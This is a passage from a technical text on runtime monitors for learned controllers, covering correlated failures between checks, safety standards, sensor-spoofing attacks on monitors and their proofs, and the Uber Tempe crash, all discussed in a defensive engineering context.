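Different sensors can share a weakness. The laser scanner is a good check on the camera for detecting overturned trucks, but a poor one in thick fog, which scatters both visible light and laser beams. Radar works much better in fog.

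If a type of truck is missing from the training images, two detectors trained on those images will both lack examples of it. An autoencoder has to share the network's training images, because it learns from them what is familiar to the network. But if a dirty lens spoiled some of those images, the autoencoder also learns to rebuild dirty images and will not flag them in operation. Designers who let a monitor read the network's activations deliberately accept some dependence in return for more information.

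### Two checks that each miss 1 per cent

Suppose checks A and B each miss 1 per cent of dangerous faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

P(A and B miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

Suppose checks A and B each miss 1 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both checks miss only 0.01 per cent of faults, or one in 10,000. If half of B's misses are faults that A also misses, both miss 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. That is fifty times as many, and adding B to A then only halves the number of missed faults.

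Two checks can have correlated misses even if they share only the weather. Suppose one fault in ten occurs in fog, where each check misses 10 per cent of faults, and neither misses any in clear weather. Each check then misses 1 per cent of faults overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of faults, ten times the 0.01 per cent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

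The same reasoning applies to a network and its monitor. The important measure is how often the monitor fails on the inputs that the network gets wrong. A miss rate measured on randomly chosen obstacles can be far too low, because the monitor may detect most of them but tend to miss the same ones as the network.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Safety engineers had proposed writing several versions of a program separately and having them vote on the output, hoping that different programmers would make different mistakes. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million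 more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs. A program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of the same inputs, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall.

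About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and they did not blame the specification for these mistakes.

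A second program still helped a great deal in the experiment. By the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That is more than thirty times the 0.4 expected if the programs had failed independently. The experiment counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. Comparing their outputs would still reveal such a disagreement, which is enough where a safe default exists. In the Airbus A310, for example, a large enough difference between two separately written programs disconnects the computer control of the slats and flaps, and the crew can land safely using backup procedures.

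Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of the voting method still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accuse some of them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates required of the most demanding systems. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure.

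The experiment gives no error rate for neural networks. Its programs were at most about a thousand lines long and had a complete specification, which a vehicle-detection network lacks. But the suggested cause, that some inputs are hard for everyone, probably applies even more strongly to networks. A small or half-hidden pedestrian is hard for any detector, and two networks trained on the same images have the same gaps in their training data, even if they start from different random weights. Grosvenor and colleagues see the same problem when one language model judges another.

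*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification, now that language models let them write programs with so little effort. Twenty-seven programs from one language model may well share more mistakes than 27 programs written by different students, so the number of versions is weak evidence of diversity.

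### A monitor that is late or silent

A shared processor can also make a monitor late without changing its results. *An FPGA-based plant-on-chip platform for cyber-physical system analysis* explains that caches, interrupts and schedulers improve average processor use but make programs interfere with each other unpredictably. Suppose a monitor needs 2 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer. At a crowded junction, where the monitor matters most, the network has more objects to process and competes with the monitor for memory, so the monitor might take 50 milliseconds.

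Engineers need an upper bound on the monitor's worst-case execution time, which depends on the longest path through the program and the slowest behaviour of the hardware. This bound is hard to find for a processor with several cores and shared memory. A simple monitor on its own simple processor is much easier to analyse, even if that processor is slower on average.

The monitor may also crash and send nothing. If the switch treats a missing message as approval, the learned controller carries on unmonitored. A safer design uses a watchdog, a separate timer that hands control to the fallback unless it receives a new approval in time. The safety margin has to include this waiting time. In the truck example, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and has to take over at 46.5 metres. If the watchdog tolerates one missing message to avoid needless braking, the planner may accelerate for another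 0.1 seconds, and the takeover distance grows to 49.7 metres. The watchdog also has to check that the monitor has processed new data, because a program stuck in a loop could keep sending the same approval.

The fallback can start quickly if it has its own hardware. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a small control system that detected the failure of one processing unit, started the fallback on another and restored the saved state within 5 milliseconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 10 centimetres in that time.

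### Trusted hardware and restarts

Early versions of Simplex often ran both controllers and the monitor on the same computer, so an operating system crash could disable all three. *The System-Level Simplex Architecture for Improved Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) describes a design that avoids this by putting the fallback controller and the switching logic on separate hardware. The complex controller runs on an ordinary processor, which can freeze or fail without stopping either of them. Bak and colleagues applied the design to an inverted pendulum and a pacemaker. In the pendulum tests, it withstood faults injected into both the controller and the operating system.

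The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, showed that malicious software could reach industrial control systems. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended System-Level Simplex to deal with such attacks.

Restart-based recovery can work with a single ordinary processor. When the software fails, the whole computer restarts and loads a trusted controller from storage that the running software cannot change. The vehicle has no working controller during the restart, so it may operate only in states from which it will stay safe until the restart ends and still be recoverable then. If a restart takes two seconds, a car rolling at 20 m/s covers 40 metres before the fallback starts. With the usual 43.3 metres for stopping, it needs 83.3 metres, which is more than the laser scanner's range. Brakes that engage automatically when the computer stops sending signals would solve this problem for a car,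 but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

A restart also removes malicious software from working memory. Compromised software will not report the intrusion, so a timer outside its reach has to trigger restarts at regular intervals. After each restart, the trusted controller runs before the computer reconnects to any network. The intruder can return through the same security hole, so each interval must be too short for malicious commands to take the vehicle out of the recoverable set. At 80 metres from the truck, full acceleration would do that in about 1.1 seconds, and the restart itself takes up part of that time. The method therefore suits machines whose state changes slowly relative to their restart time.

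### Protecting perception and planning differently

Duplicating all of a car's computers is expensive. In *VAP*, Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) propose "vulnerability-adaptive protection", which gives the most protection to the parts where a hardware error does the most harm. They studied bit flips, in which radiation or a change in temperature turns a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, during a calculation. Perception tolerates many of these because a few wrong values among millions rarely change the result, but in the programs that issue the final driving commands, up to 80 per cent of injected errors affected the output.

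Wan and colleagues therefore use anomaly detection that needs little computation for perception and localisation. If a value jumps implausibly, the program repeats the calculation or substitutes an average of recent values. Planning and control run on two pieces of hardware, and the system stores the messages between programs as checkpoints, so it can repeat a faulty step. The table shows their measurements with Autoware, an open-source driving system.

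| Protection | Computing delay | Extra computing energy | Injected errors that affect the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | – | 46.5% |
| Anomaly detection everywhere | 245 ms | 33% | 24.2% |
| Running every program twice | 347 ms | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three copies of the hardware | 164 ms | 170% | 0% |
| Checkpoints everywhere | 610 ms | 92% | 0% |
| Vulnerability-adaptive protection | 173 ms | 4% | 0% |

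A car at 20 m/s travels about 18 centimetres in the extra 9 milliseconds, compared with almost 9 metres in the delay added by checkpoints everywhere. On a simulated drone, the delay rose from 871 to 897 milliseconds, and the share of failed missions fell from 12.2 per cent to zero. Anomaly detection did badly in planning and control because it flagged sudden but correct commands as errors. Replacing an emergency braking command with an average of recent values, for example, could cause a crash.

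These figures apply only to random bit flips in the processors, and the researchers assumed that error-correcting codes already protect the memory. Perception is robust to such errors but not to gaps in its training data. If the network misses the overturned truck, both copies of the planner receive the same incomplete list and produce matching outputs that treat the lane as clear.

### What the standards require

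ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for road vehicles from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Developers may split a strict requirement between two redundant parts and develop each to a lower grade, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent. This means that the two parts must not both fail from a common cause or because a fault spreads from one to the other. A weaker condition, freedom from interference, requires only that faults not spread between the parts. Partitioning on one chip can meet this weaker condition, but a shared power supply may still prevent the parts from being independent.

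DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lets developers verify a function less strictly if a monitor protects against its dangerous failures. The monitor must then meet the assurance level that the function's worst failure requires, detect the relevant faults, and keep working despite whatever makes the function fail. Because it is usually impossible to measure how different separately written versions of a program are, the standard treats them mainly as additional protection for software that has already passed its normal verification.

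The most specific standard for runtime assurance is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It requires designers to detect and handle failures of the monitor, switch and fallback, and to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery. The aircraft may use the system only in conditions covered by at least one monitor and at least one fallback. However, the standard only recommends partitioning, and monitors that use different methods and inputs are optional.

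Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and fallback need the level of assurance that the function they protect would otherwise require. This is a serious obstacle for learned monitors such as autoencoders, because engineers who cannot verify a network well enough to let it steer an aircraft will have much the same difficulty verifying a second network that supervises the first.

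Aviation has no finished standard for verifying either network. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing one together, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), expected in June 2027.

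The European regulator, EASA, has also only proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it published in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period ended in March and that the agency had yet to respond to the comments in September. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. So far, only a draft concept paper covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention, and EASA invited comments on it until August (EASA, 2026).

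## When an attacker falsifies what the monitor sees

Separate hardware and sensors protect a monitor from many common-cause faults, but its decisions still depend on accurate measurements. An attacker who falsifies those measurements can keep the learned controller in charge while the car approaches the truck, even though the monitor works as designed. Falsified readings do not occur at a fixed rate as random errors do, so a safety argument has to cover the worst readings the attacker could produce.

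### What the attacker controls

Al-Eryani studies this problem in mobile phone networks. A learned controller moves traffic between neighbouring radio cells, and a monitor hands control to a fallback before a cell overloads. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can easily buy. The paper distinguishes three kinds of attacker that people often confuse.

The truthful attacker changes the world itself, for instance by creating real traffic in one cell or parking a truck across a lane, and the sensors report the change correctly. Because the monitor receives accurate data, runtime assurance works as long as the fallback is strong enough. In a simulated network, the monitor switched to the fallback correctly with both two and five extra connections per period, but the fallback could shed enough load only with two.

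The channel attacker falsifies some of the measurements and may also influence the learned controller. The platform attacker changes the system itself, for instance by taking over a base station or a car's brake software. The monitor's model then no longer describes the system, so Al-Eryani's results apply only to the channel attacker.

Some attacks are harder to classify because whether they falsify the monitor's input depends on which data it reads. *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on vehicles and drones (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), describes how ordinary objects such as cardboard and signs can mislead a network that interprets laser data, even though nobody has touched the sensor. A monitor that reads the raw distances still receives accurate measurements, while one that reads the network's output receives a false measurement.

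Authentication only partly protects a monitor from falsified data. A digital signature shows that a message came from a particular sensor and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its content is true. A satellite navigation receiver that picks up a counterfeit signal computes a wrong position and sends it with a valid signature. Signatures still stop an attacker from changing messages between the sensor and the monitor, which leaves fewer measurements open to falsification.

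### How many sensors are enough

As with ordinary sensor faults, a monitor can identify one false reading if it has three identical, noise-free sensors, but with two it can tell only that they disagree. A car needs 2q + 1 identical sensors to correct q false readings, but only q + 1 to detect that something is wrong. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) shows more generally that no method can reliably reconstruct the state once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors. The value of q is an assumption, and the monitor cannot always tell from the readings whether the attacker controls more than q sensors.

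Counting sensors becomes harder when they measure different things. Suppose a vehicle on a straight track has two position sensors and three speed sensors. The monitor can calculate speed from successive positions, but it can't calculate position from speed readings without knowing where the vehicle started. So even with five sensors, one false position sensor is enough to leave the vehicle's position in doubt. A third position sensor would remove that doubt.

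The general condition for correcting q false channels, where a channel is one stream of measurements, is 2q-sparse observability, which means that the history of measurements still determines the system's state after any 2q channels are removed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved an equivalent condition: every difference between two states must at some point affect more than 2q channels. They assumed that the attacker always controls the same channels, since taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state.

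### The theorem

Fawzi and colleagues asked when one can recover the state. Al-Eryani asks when a Simplex-style monitor can still keep its safety guarantee, and assumes the following:

- The system follows a known linear model. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, apart from small disturbances, and each honest measurement is a linear function of the state.
- Honest measurements contain no noise.
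- The switch to the fallback takes no time.
- The attacker controls at most q channels, always the same ones, and can give them any values. The attacker cannot change the system itself.
- The fallback keeps the system safe from every state in the recoverable set, which contains the permitted set.
- The monitor hands control to the fallback only once the state has left the permitted set.
- If a difference between two states affects no more than 2q channels, the learned controller can drive the system far enough in that direction to leave the safe set.

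Under these assumptions, the monitor can guarantee safety against every such attack and every behaviour of the learned controller if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose two states both explain the measurements. Each explanation treats at most q channels as false, so at least all but 2q channels fit both states. By 2q-sparse observability, those channels determine the state, so the two states are the same. The monitor therefore knows the true state, and the usual Simplex argument applies. (Strictly, this step also needs the disturbances to be absent or known, because the result it borrows from Fawzi and colleagues allows no unknown ones.)

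To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails. Then some difference z between two states affects only 2q channels. Let b be a harmless state inside the permitted set, and let the true state be b + αz, with α large enough that the true state is outside the safe set. Divide the 2q affected channels into groups 1 and 2, with q channels each, and let the attacker control group 1.

| Channels | Measurements | If the state is b + αz | If the state is b |
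|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Fit b | False | True |
| Group 2 | Fit b + αz | True | False |
| All others | Fit both states | True | True |

Each explanation requires exactly q false channels, so the monitor cannot tell which is correct. If the true state were b, the monitor would have to keep the learned controller in charge. It receives the same data when the true state is b + αz, so it keeps the controller in charge then too, and the system leaves the safe set. More computing power or a better detection algorithm would not prevent this.

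The table also shows why the threshold is 2q when the attacker controls only q channels. The attacker can make b plausible by falsifying only half of the affected channels, because the monitor cannot rule out that the other half was falsified instead.

Only this second half of the proof needs the last assumption in the list, and that assumption can fail. In a simulated ring of six cells, a learned controller could reach the hidden direction with three or more actuators, but not with one or two. An attacker also needs a very accurate model of the system. The falsification left detectable traces in 92 per cent of trials when the attacker's model was wrong by 1 per cent, and in 76 per cent when it was wrong by half a per cent. This need for accuracy helps protect the system, but is not enough to rely on alone.

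### Measuring only what safety requires

A monitor only has to detect whether the system is close to a safety limit, so it doesn't need the whole state. Al-Eryani proves a second version of the theorem, which requires only that the safety-relevant part of the state be recoverable after any 2q channels are removed. For the vehicle with two position sensors and three speed sensors, the speed can be recovered from any single channel. A monitor that enforces only a speed limit can therefore tolerate two false channels, but one that enforces a position limit can tolerate none.

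Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, had used essentially the same condition to design safe controllers. Their example is a vehicle moving in two dimensions, with two sensors for each position coordinate and each speed. If an attacker falsifies one sensor, the vehicle can always determine its speeds but not its position, so they can guarantee in advance that it will obey a speed limit, but not that it will stay within a boundary.

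In Al-Eryani's ring of six cells with eight channels, the monitor tolerates one false channel if the load of every cell matters, two if only one cell matters, and three if the safety limit applies to the total load. A limit on the total load raised the number of false channels tolerated in 78 per cent of 32 other networks, but never when the cells formed a one-way chain. The total load can stay within its limit while a single cell is overloaded, so engineers should not choose a safety condition merely because it is easy to protect.

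Trusted channels, which the attacker cannot influence, can help even more. A base station can count its own traffic without relying on data from phones. With six phone-based channels and two such counters, the ring tolerates one false channel. With a third counter, the counters alone determine the state, so the monitor can ignore the phones even if all six phone-based channels are false. If the monitor did not know which channels to trust, the third counter would raise the number of false channels tolerated only from one to two. The position of the counters also matters. In this ring, two neighbouring counters protected the monitor better than two on opposite sides.

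A car has fewer trustworthy channels. Tan and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers falsified even the speed readings that anti-lock brakes use. Speed sensors also cannot measure the distance to the truck, and any sensor that can must receive light, sound or radio waves from outside, where an attacker can interfere.

### Trading availability for safety

Without enough uncompromised channels, several states may fit the data, and the monitor needs a rule for dealing with them. Al-Eryani compared five monitors in a simulated network that could tolerate one false channel, but the attacker controlled two. The load had to stay within 1 of its target.

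| Monitor | Left the safe set | Largest deviation | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one consistent state, which the attacker can determine | Yes, at step 16 | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses the best compromise between all channels (least squares) | No | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switches whenever more than one state fits | No | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switches if any consistent state is outside the permitted set | No | 0.58 | Step 13 |
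| Same rule, but applied to outdated states | Yes, at step 16 | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The monitor in the first row failed completely. When the network left the safe set, the monitor's estimate of the deviation was 65 times too small. The least-squares monitor reacted in time because the false readings reduced its estimate without hiding the problem, but another attack might hide it. The third monitor was safe but stopped using the learned controller much earlier than necessary.

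The fourth monitor, which Al-Eryani calls set-valued, checks every state that fits the data and switches if any of them is outside the permitted set. Without noise, the true state always fits the data, so the monitor always switches when the true state leaves the set. It may also switch while the true state is still inside, so it does not contradict the theorem, which covers only monitors that never do this. The monitor uses several successive measurements to work out the state at the start of the measurement period. As the last row shows, it must then project every candidate state forward to the present before applying the rule.

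An attacker can exploit a set-valued monitor to force the fallback to take over. Suppose the truck is 80 metres away and the car has two distance sensors. If the attacker makes one of them report 35 metres, the monitor has to treat both distances as possible and brake. This braking is needless, but it would be right if the truck were 35 metres away and the 80-metre reading were false. A monitor that reads only these two sensors cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot avoid both needless braking and a possible crash.

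In Al-Eryani's view, this turns an undetectable safety failure into a limited, visible loss of availability. That is a good trade for a phone network, which only runs less efficiently under its fallback. It is less attractive for a car, because hard braking on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision and a stopped car can block an ambulance. An attacker who can choose where and when to trigger the fallback may be able to cause harm without defeating the monitor.

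### Noise and imperfect models

Real sensors are noisy, which enlarges the set of consistent states. Suppose a truck is 80 metres away and three sensors measure the distance, each with an error of up to one metre, but one of them is false. If an honest sensor reads 81 metres and the false one reads 83, the monitor cannot rule out 82 metres, because it fits both readings. Any distance that fits two sensors must fit at least one honest one, so it is at most two metres from the truth. The set-valued monitor might therefore brake two metres too early, at 48.5 metres instead of 46.5. With only two sensors, one of them false, the error has no such limit.

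Al-Eryani proves a similar result for linear systems with a known limit v on the noise. The set-valued monitor is always safe. It never interrupts the learned controller needlessly if and only if

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀).

Here γ measures how clearly safety-relevant differences still show up when the 2q channels that matter most for detecting them are removed. The learned controller should be free to act up to a deviation of τ₀, and the monitor switches at τ. In the simulated network, γ is 0.913, τ₀ is 0.2 and τ is 0.3. This γ is high enough for noise of 0.03, which requires at least 0.6. Noise of 0.1 requires at least 2, so at that level the attacker can cause needless interruptions. If the noise is unbounded, as in the Gaussian model, even the safety guarantee holds only with some probability. The attack in the second half of the theorem's proof works at any noise level, because both explanations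 produce identical data.

The linear model is a bigger obstacle for driverless cars. The theorem requires an equation that connects each measurement to the state, and nobody has one for a camera network's object list. Errors in the model can also make a system look better protected than it is. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's model from 400 samples, the error was only about 0.14 per cent, yet the exact test showed the monitor tolerating three false channels instead of one. That result relied on differences so small that any real noise would hide them. Engineers should therefore state how small a difference they count as visible.

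The theorem also does not cover attackers who alternate between channels. In a companion paper, Al-Eryani shows that they can defeat some systems that withstand an attacker whose channels are fixed.

### Acting safely without knowing the state

The fallback may need reliable measurements too. A car that brakes in a straight line can do without them, but a drone that has to stay inside a permitted area cannot. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, therefore look for a command that is safe in every plausible state. Their filter tries every combination of sensors that could be honest, calculates the state that each combination implies, and discards combinations whose readings contradict each other by more than the noise allows. It then chooses the command closest to the main controller's that satisfies

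h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) for every plausible state x.

Here h is a barrier function, as in the safety filters described earlier, and γ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

The researchers tested the secure filter on a drone that flew around a square area with two sets of position and speed readings, one of which contained a false channel. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the area when a position reading was frozen, scaled down or shifted, but not when it was noisy. After the secure filter took over, the drone returned to the area and continued its route, although it kept further away from one side when the reading was shifted. Both sets were copies of the same data until the researchers falsified one, so the test did not include the ordinary disagreements between separate sensors.

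The safety proof assumes that a suitable command always exists. If the plausible states are far apart, one may require flying left and another flying right. The researchers then command the drone to stop moving, which is sensible in a fenced area but would not work for an aeroplane. The number of possible combinations of false sensors also grows quickly, from 56 when three of eight sensors are false to about 30 million when ten of 30 are. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) studies ways to avoid checking them all, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the filter to nonlinear systems.

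### Emergency braking with false laser detections

Automatic emergency braking is a simple monitor that many cars already have. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested what happens when it receives false detections from a laser scanner (lidar). Their simulated car brakes hard when it estimates that it will hit an obstacle within 1.2 seconds, and its cruise control keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. They changed the list of detected objects in ways that earlier studies of attacks had reported, instead of simulating the attacks themselves.

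Removing a real vehicle from the list was the most dangerous change. When the vehicle ahead was missing for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the car crashed in 27.3 per cent of the runs. The car treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and so braked 0.6 seconds late on average, a delay in which it travels 12 metres at 20 m/s. Phantom obstacles caused needless emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of the highway runs. Almost three quarters of the phantoms that triggered it lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

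Less drastic errors also affected the car's braking. When the car overestimated distances by 20 per cent, it braked half a second late. When detections flickered from one frame to the next, it alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4 per cent of the runs.

Ganiuly and colleagues then added three safeguards that use only the inputs and outputs of the braking system:

| Safeguard | Effect |
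|---|---|
| Brake hard only if the obstacle appears in three frames in a row | 63.7% fewer needless emergency stops |
| Limit how quickly the braking force can change | Alternating braking disappeared in 78.5% of affected runs |
| Slow down when detections become unstable | Collisions after a vanished vehicle fell from 27.3% to 9.4%; trips took 6.8% longer |
| All three together | 68.9% fewer collisions and 54.1% fewer needless emergency stops |

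The improvement is large for such simple rules, but a crash in one run in eleven is still far too many. The three-frame rule works mainly because most of the phantoms were brief, but it also delays braking for a real obstacle that appears suddenly. Needless stops fell less with all three safeguards than with the three-frame rule alone. The safeguards may interfere with each other, or the two figures may cover different sets of runs.

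There is reason for some caution about the exact percentages. The car should make an emergency stop only when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. In the runs without false detections, it made emergency stops in 6.1 per cent of cases even though the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, possibly because the car used its own estimates while the researchers recorded the true values. The percentages also depend on how often and for how long the researchers changed the object list, so they do not show how likely a real attack is to succeed.

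A real attacker would face further obstacles. Zhang and colleagues point out that false data often have to be precise and last for several frames, and that another sensor may contradict them. The braking system in this simulation relied on one scanner, so no other sensor could contradict the false data. Researchers had tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against systems that combine sensors, so it is unclear how many of the others would work on such systems. Combining sensors doesn't guarantee protection, since some attacks influence the combined result through a single sensor or mislead the camera and the laser at the same time.

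### Detecting attacks from residuals

The residuals that help engineers locate ordinary faults can also reveal attacks if a model predicts the expected value, as in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021). If the car was 50 metres from the truck and has since travelled 2 metres, the next reading should be about 48. A reading of 80 gives a residual of 32 metres and raises an alarm.

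The alarm threshold affects both the balance between false alarms and missed faults and how much false data an attacker can introduce unnoticed. For a class of linear systems, *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) shows that the bound on the error an undetected attacker can cause falls linearly as the threshold is lowered. In simulations of 1,000 randomly generated systems, lowering the threshold to three quarters of the level that rules out false alarms often caused no significant rise in false alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the threshold randomly between periods to limit the possible damage in some periods and avoid false alarms in others.

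A lower threshold does not always limit the damage. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows that an attacker who knows the system completely may be able to push the estimated state arbitrarily far from the truth while keeping the residual within its normal range. As in Al-Eryani's proof, the attack goes undetected because the false measurements fit a possible state of the system. Residuals are therefore most useful against attackers who know the system incompletely or control too few channels.

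### Recovering from a detected attack

Recovery has received less attention than detection. In *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found only 30 relevant papers from a ten-year period. They define recovery as returning the physical system to a desired condition, for example by parking a car on the hard shoulder. They call recovery shallow if the usual controller continues with corrected data, and deep if a special recovery controller takes over, as in Simplex.

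Shallow recovery requires the system to identify which sensors are under attack. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents DeLorean, which does this for drones and ground robots and then replaces the false readings with estimates based on data from before the attack. When several sensors were under attack, DeLorean identified 96 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the unaffected ones. It started recovery unnecessarily a quarter as often as three other diagnosis methods. The attack must be detected early, because otherwise the stored data may already be false.

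Estimates from old data also become less accurate with time. Suppose a car loses its distance sensor and assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. If that vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², the estimated gap is wrong by ½ × 6 × t², which is 3 metres after one second and 27 metres after three. *RACF* (2026) found a similar limit on a small test car that corrects its camera's distance estimate when the laser scanner contradicts it. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the false data continued for three seconds. For longer attacks, the car needs another sensor that the attacker has not compromised, or it must slow down.

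A system also has to decide when to begin recovery. *TRACER* (2026) makes this decision for adaptive cruise control by checking whether the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead still match normal driving. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a gradual response instead. Their system, RAIL, combines three warning signs: a difference between planned and actual steering, a short time to collision, and an unusual pattern of laser readings. Each sign has a risk r between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the total score is

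1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃).

When the score exceeds a threshold, RAIL mixes the learned controller's command with a safer one, such as lighter steering or more braking. Wasif and colleagues intend a single strong warning sign to be enough to trigger this. Because the weights add up to 1, one sign at its maximum gives a score of only 0.33 when the weights are equal, so the threshold has to be lower than that.

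In simulations with phantom obstacles, RAIL had a success rate of 80 per cent, and 11 per cent of the attacks led to a collision or made the car leave the road. When the attacker altered the steering and acceleration commands instead, RAIL's success rate was 68 per cent, and 34 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Better measurements cannot fully protect against altered commands, because the attacker already has access to the platform.

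## What the monitor and the learned component may tell each other

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's driving system took control. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons for this. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system might have misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to rank two braking commands if both systems sent one.

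Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded her earlier positions, so the system did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had designed the system to hold back braking for one second in such cases and rely on the human operator. The system did not alert the operator when that second began, and she had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

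Volvo later simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The car did not have to stop completely to avoid her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risk.

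After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo when each braking command should take priority, so that both systems could run together. The incompatibility that Uber had earlier dealt with by removing the monitor was therefore a solvable engineering problem.

### One-way supervision

In traditional runtime assurance, the monitor reads the learned component's output and may override it, but does not use learned information to decide what is safe. The learned component usually receives no explanation when the monitor overrides it.

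This rule exists because an error in one component's output can cause errors in any component that uses it. Suppose the laser check in the truck example took the lane's position from the camera network and ignored everything outside that lane. If the network placed the lane two metres too far to the left, the check might ignore the overturned truck. Engineers would then have to verify the network to verify its monitor, but they need the monitor because they cannot verify the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reads ISO 26262 and DO-178C as prohibiting such use of unverified learned information.

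Restricting information exchange between the monitor and the learned component has drawbacks. A monitor without lane information may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane, and a planner that receives no explanation from the monitor cannot steer around an obstacle that only the monitor has detected.

### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) works out in detail a design similar to the laser check in the truck example. It lists four fatal crashes, including the one in Tempe, in which a driving system failed to detect an obstacle or disregarded it. The monitor finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that involves no training and does not identify what the obstacles are.

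The laser scanner sends out a vertical stack of beams as it rotates. On flat ground, the points where neighbouring beams land form a nearly level line. If one beam lands on the road and the next hits an upright surface, the line between the two points rises steeply. The algorithm assigns a point to an obstacle when the slope changes by more than a chosen threshold of 10 degrees.

Because this rule is simple geometry, they could prove which obstacles it detects. The beams spread out with distance, so a low obstacle far away may fit between two of them. Detection is certain if an obstacle of height y at distance x satisfies

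y ≥ kx + b,

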